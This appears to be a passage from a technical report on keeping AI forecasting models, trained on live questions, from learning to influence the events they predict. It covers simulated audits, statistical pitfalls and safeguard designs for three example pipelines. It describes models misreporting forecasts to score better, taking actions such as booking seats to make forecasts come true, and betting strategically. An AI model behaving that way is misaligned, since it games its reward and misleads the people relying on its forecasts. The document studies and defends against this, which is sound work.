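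In a simulation, the auditor sets β, which describes how readers react to a forecast, and so knows both the honest answer and the one that would score best. The auditor tells the model the rule for how readers react and how its answer will be scored.

| Simulated world | Honest forecast | Best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam, β = −0.2 | 30% | 33% |
| Concert, β = 0.2 | 30% | 23% |
| Concert, β = 0.4 | 30% | 0% |
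| Medicine shortage | 60% | 100% |

The worlds with large gaps between the best-scoring forecast and the correct one are the most useful, because ordinary error can't easily explain an answer of 0% where 30% is correct. Such gaps aren't hard to find, since the best-scoring forecast in simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues was often wrong by more than five to ten percentage points.

An auditor can also train copies of the model inside these worlds to test the algorithm. For the concert with β = 0.2, the earlier calculation implies that a copy trained with a baseline that ignores the outcome, as in PPO, should drift towards 23%, while a copy trained with GRPO, without dividing by the spread, should stay near 30%. If both copies can book seats before they forecast, both should learn to do so. Unlike a real pipeline, a simulation can produce as many outcomes as the test requires.

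In both of their simple tests, Krueger and colleagues gave the learner an intended way to improve its score and a way that relied on influence. The settings were so simple that a learner with a reason to use its influence would almost certainly do so. The training method that often failed these tests also caused extra change in the simulated news recommender, so the tests were informative about a more complicated setting. The models were tiny and did not use language, so these results can guide the design of a test for a language model but can't replace such a test.

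### False alarms

Published forecasts may appear to influence events only because they were better informed than the unpublished ones. Suppose a company publishes the forecasts its analysts trust most and holds back the doubtful ones. Events will match the published forecasts more often even if nobody reads them. The same happens if the company updates published forecasts with fresh news but leaves the hidden ones alone. Storing all the forecasts before randomly choosing which to publish, and analysing only the stored versions, prevents both errors.

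Past records can't easily replace a random draw. *Price as Focal Point* notes that donors, journalists and campaign staff react to polls, debates and market prices at the same time, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate. If a candidate's donations rise after a favourable forecast, the poll behind the forecast may have persuaded the donors.

Even in a randomised trial, releasing a forecast may have changed how the outcome was labelled rather than the event itself. If the resolver has read the published forecasts, a second resolver who hasn't seen them should check the outcomes. If a difference between the groups disappears with the second set of labels, that suggests the forecasts influenced the first resolver.

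Training can also change the model without teaching it to influence outcomes. Leaked outcomes can make its forecasts bolder and more accurate, and dividing rewards by their spread can make it overconfident. Paleka and colleagues describe another possible cause, strategic betting. Before an evenly matched election, a model could pick one candidate and base all its forecasts about later politics on that candidate winning. Half the time, a whole batch of bold forecasts would come true together, even though the model had influenced none of the outcomes. The auditor should therefore count such a batch as one event and repeat the test over several unrelated events.

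### What a null result permits

A result that isn't statistically significant may provide almost no information. Sixty days after Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices in a set of markets, 46 of the markets had resolved. A resolved market's final price largely reflects the outcome, so comparing the final prices of markets pushed up and markets pushed down is in effect a small test of whether moving a price changes the event. The estimated difference was 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −27 to +44, which is compatible with no influence and with a very large one.

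A larger trial lets the auditor conclude more. If 1,370 questions per group show no difference, the confidence interval runs from about −3.4 to +3.4 points, so the auditor can rule out a larger average effect for those questions, readers and that period. But the trial could miss a 50-point effect on 2% of questions, because it would raise the average by only one point. The finding also stops applying if the forecasts gain a much larger audience or the company connects them to its ordering software.

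Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner being tested may fail to exploit an incentive because it lacks the ability, hasn't trained for long enough or was lucky. An auditor can check the test by training a copy of the model to seek influence in a simulated world and seeing whether the test detects it. If it does, a pass by the real model is reasonable evidence that this checkpoint lacks the habit trained into the copy; otherwise, a pass means little. A more capable model, or the same model after more live training, would need to be tested again.

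## Combining the safeguards in three example pipelines

The six safeguards overlap, so a developer rarely needs all of them.

| Safeguard | Channel it closes | Training data it costs | Loss to users | What to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions only | Release and tools | Every live question | A model with no live practice | The pipeline stored each outcome before the first rollout |
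| Question screen | Release, for the questions it catches | 22% in the example below | None, if the developer still releases forecasts on the removed questions | The screen's recall on a labelled set |
| Read-only tools | Actions during a rollout | None | Probably very little | Network rules and request logs |
| Withholding until resolution | Release | None, but rewards on long questions come late | Forecasts arrive too late to act on | Who can read the stored forecasts or query the model |
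| Random withholding of 10% | Release | 90% | One forecast in ten | The random draw, and that it covers whole events |
| Separate published model | Rewards for released forecasts | Questions that a released forecast could affect | A model that is some weeks old | The register of released forecasts and the outcomes behind each checkpoint |

None of the live safeguards protects the label, so every pipeline also needs a resolver that never sees the forecasts.

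### Pairs that overlap and pairs that need each other

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents training set-ups as diagrams, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. In the diagram of a counterfactual oracle, no arrow leads from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world. A developer can draw a forecasting pipeline the same way to check whether two safeguards are redundant. They are if they cut the same path from forecast to reward, but both may be necessary if they cut different paths.

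Three pairs are largely redundant:

- Screening adds nothing to resolved-question training, because no new forecast can change a finished event.
- Screening adds little to random withholding. Nobody reads the forecasts that earn a reward, so it doesn't matter whether readers could have changed those events.
- Random withholding and a separate published model both prevent released forecasts from earning a reward, so a developer usually needs only one of them.

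Two other pairs of safeguards work only when used together. Withholding forecasts also requires read-only tools, because a rollout that changes the event itself is rewarded even if nobody reads the forecast. Publishing a separate model also requires the register, because the published model's forecasts can change the outcomes on which the private copy trains.

### How many questions remain each day

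The example starts with FutureWorld's 2,047 candidate questions a day and applies each loss in turn. The last column replaces the 22% screen with a much stricter one, for a service that mainly forecasts politics.

| | Mixed topics | Mainly politics |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate questions | 2,047 | 2,047 |
| Resolved on time | 1,317 | 1,317 |
| Left after the screen | 1,028 | 337 |
| Random 10% of those | 103 | 34 |
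| Random 10% with no screen | 132 | 132 |

These rates come from different settings, so the results are only illustrative. Han and colleagues averaged the number of candidates over seven observations and measured the share of missing outcomes over five days, on daily batches of 500. The 22% follows from assumptions about how many questions are influenceable and how often the screen errs, and the 10% is a design choice. Multiplying the rates also assumes that flagged questions resolve on time as often as unflagged ones.

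The 22% is the least certain figure. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) sorted 22,185 political betting markets by who decides the outcome. A single person decides 40.4% of them, a group or institution decides 34.0%, and the general public decides 25.6%. A screen that removed every market decided by a person or group would remove about 74%, which gives the last column. Such a screen is probably too strict, since many officials would ignore a forecast. The brief also measures the risk of insider trading, not the risk that a forecast changes the outcome.

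Filters for question quality can remove even more. FutureWorld's 2,047 questions have already passed these filters, but a developer building a new set should expect large losses. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, kept 1,499 of 14,073 machine-written questions, or 11%. Chandak and colleagues kept 7%. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, kept 392 of about 10,000 questions from forecasting sites, or 4%. Their examples of noise include a question about whether the odds in its own market would close above 50%, which traders could have decided by placing bets.

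### A research group that publishes a finished model

This group can train entirely on resolved questions, and its first model needs no other safeguard against influence. The group's main worry is leakage.

This pipeline follows the procedure for resolved-question training. It collects recent events with dated evidence, stores the outcomes, trains the model, tests it on later questions, and only then publishes it.

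A searchable archive is worth building, because research tools improved the Brier score of all 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested on Forecast-Dojo. A group that can wait a few months could instead save live search results before the events happen, as Bosse and colleagues did in October 2025 for questions they resolved in January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, released after they had collected the evidence, could still forecast from the saved results.

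The group should also decide in advance how it will choose the final checkpoint. Turtel and colleagues fixed the training procedure beforehand and did not select among models. A group that wants to compare checkpoints can set aside some resolved questions for that purpose.

The group can reject the other safeguards:

- A screen would discard good data for no benefit. At 22%, it would cost a dataset like that of Chandak and colleagues about 11,500 of its 52,183 questions.
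- Embargoes and random withholding have nothing to protect, since the model makes its training forecasts after the events.
- The first model needs no separate published version, because the group releases no forecasts before training ends.

The last point stops being true once the group starts on a successor, because the group has no record of the forecasts that other people make with the published model. Screening is redundant for the first model, but for the successor the group should either screen events that ended after the first model's publication or leave them out.

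### A company that sells forecasts to clients

Clients pay for early forecasts, so the company can't withhold them until the events are over. It should sell forecasts from a frozen model and train a private copy on live questions.

1. Train a starting model on resolved questions.
2. Freeze one copy for clients, and record every forecast it gives them in the register.
3. Each day, screen the new candidate questions and remove any that the register links to a client's forecast.
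4. Let the private copy forecast the rest with read-only tools, and seal its answers from clients, staff and the company's own software.
5. After the events, check the register again, determine the outcomes without looking at the forecasts, and update the copy.
6. Every month or so, test the copy against the clients' model on new private questions, and replace the clients' model if the copy is better.

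The starting model may already be good enough. In the experiment Thinking Machines published, training on resolved questions took Mantic's model from below all the leading general models to slightly above them. The company should check that live training improves on such a model before paying for the rest of the pipeline.

Screening leaves the company with about 1,028 scored questions a day, before it removes any that match the register. That is about three times as many as FutureWorld scores, so the company can discard every flagged question and still have enough to train on. The company screens questions before their outcomes are known, so the copy has to forecast about 1,597 questions to get those 1,028 rewards. With four rollouts per question, that is nearly 6,400 rollouts a day, compared with FutureWorld's 2,000.

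The flagged questions include many that clients care about, such as whether a factory will close. Because the private copy's own forecasts stay sealed, it could also train on flagged questions that no released forecast bears on. This would add as many as 290 questions a day. The company should do this only after an auditor has confirmed that the register is complete, since one missing entry could let a client's reaction into the training data.

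The screen also matters because watching clients afterwards is a poor substitute. If a client drops a supplier after reading that the supplier may fail, the company can't tell whether the forecast was the reason. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, similarly argue that betting exchanges should refuse to list contracts whose outcomes traders can influence, instead of relying on punishment later. Their model is life insurance, where the law does not recognise a policy that amounts to a bet on a stranger's life, whether or not the policyholder tries to kill the stranger.

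The company should reject four alternatives:

- An embargo on clients' forecasts would remove most of what they pay for.
- Random withholding would take about 205 forecasts a day from users if clients wanted all 2,047, and would leave only 132 scored questions, or 103 with the screen.
- Market prices would provide faster labels, but clients may trade on the forecasts and move those prices.
- The model's record with existing clients would be a misleading basis for choosing checkpoints. In the worst case that Rodemann and colleagues analyse, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite.

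### A public service with widely read forecasts on policy and markets

The company's design would work badly for this service. The service publishes forecasts about events its readers could change, so the register would exclude most policy questions from training and leave mainly topics such as weather and sport. Random withholding is the better choice because it lets the model train on readers' live questions.

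1. Train a starting model on resolved questions, preferably from before the service published its first forecasts.
2. Group the day's questions so that linked events stay together.
3. List the warnings that the service will always publish, and never train on their outcomes.
4. Withhold a random 10% of the remaining groups, and publish all other forecasts to everyone at the same time.
5. After the withheld questions resolve, score their forecasts and publish them.
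6. Update the model once a month, using only the withheld forecasts.

The service needs to group questions about policy and markets with particular care. If it publishes a forecast that the central bank will cut interest rates, traders may react and move the currency and bank shares. The published forecast would then have helped to determine the outcome of a withheld forecast about the currency. One draw should therefore cover the rate decision, the currency and the bank shares. Before scoring the withheld questions, the service should also check them against its published forecasts for any links the grouping missed.

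If few warnings are exempt, the service scores about 132 questions a day, or nearly 4,000 a month. The monthly total is about as many as all of AlphaBet's dated training tasks, but grouping reduces the independent evidence. With five questions per group, the 132 questions come from only about 26 groups a day. Policy questions also often take weeks to resolve, so the first rewards would arrive later than in FutureWorld.

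A single model is enough here. Updating it monthly instead of daily gives reviewers time to check each version, but the read-only tools are still necessary.

The service should not screen out influenceable questions before the draw. The 22% screen would reduce the number of scored questions from 132 to 103 a day, and the 29 removed would be the ones that random withholding is meant to protect. The stricter screen for politics would leave only 34. A full embargo would defeat the purpose of a public service.

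Publishing only rounded numbers would not be an adequate substitute. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second kind of oracle, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. A forecaster limited to multiples of ten percentage points would be a version of this. It couldn't write a persuasive argument, but it could still gain by misreporting. In the concert example, where the honest forecast is 30%, forecasting 20% would improve the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.208 (lower is better).

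The service could also learn from the roughly 1,842 forecasts it publishes each day by grading the research behind them without using the outcomes. Chai and colleagues found that the benefit of this depended on the set-up. Their model's accuracy on 126 Polymarket questions fell from 70% to 65% when they trained it using PPO with one grade for each whole rollout, and they got better results with PPO by grading each segment of the research separately. So the service should test this privately before using it on the public model. It should also not adjust the grader to match the public forecasts' scores.

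### What an outside reviewer should see

For all three pipelines, the reviewer should ask for:

- a diagram of every path from the model's forecasts and tool calls to its reward, including the people and programs that can read the forecasts;
- the times at which the pipeline stored each question, its evidence, its forecasts and its outcome, with the source that settled the answer;
- the resolver's instructions and inputs, and a sample of outcomes that a person has checked (for Bosse and colleagues, an expert found four errors in 100, at about 13 minutes per question);
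- the list of tools, the log of web requests and complete records of individual rollouts, like those that Afifi and colleagues released;
- the reward code and training settings, including the baseline and whether the algorithm divides rewards by their spread;
- the scores that the developer used to choose between checkpoints;
- a list of discarded questions, with the reason for each.

The company should add its register of released forecasts, the screen's decisions and test results, the access log for sealed forecasts, and a list of every outcome that contributed to the clients' model. The public service should add its event groups, the list of warnings it always publishes, the access log for withheld forecasts, and the random draws, with proof that it fixed the seed beforehand.
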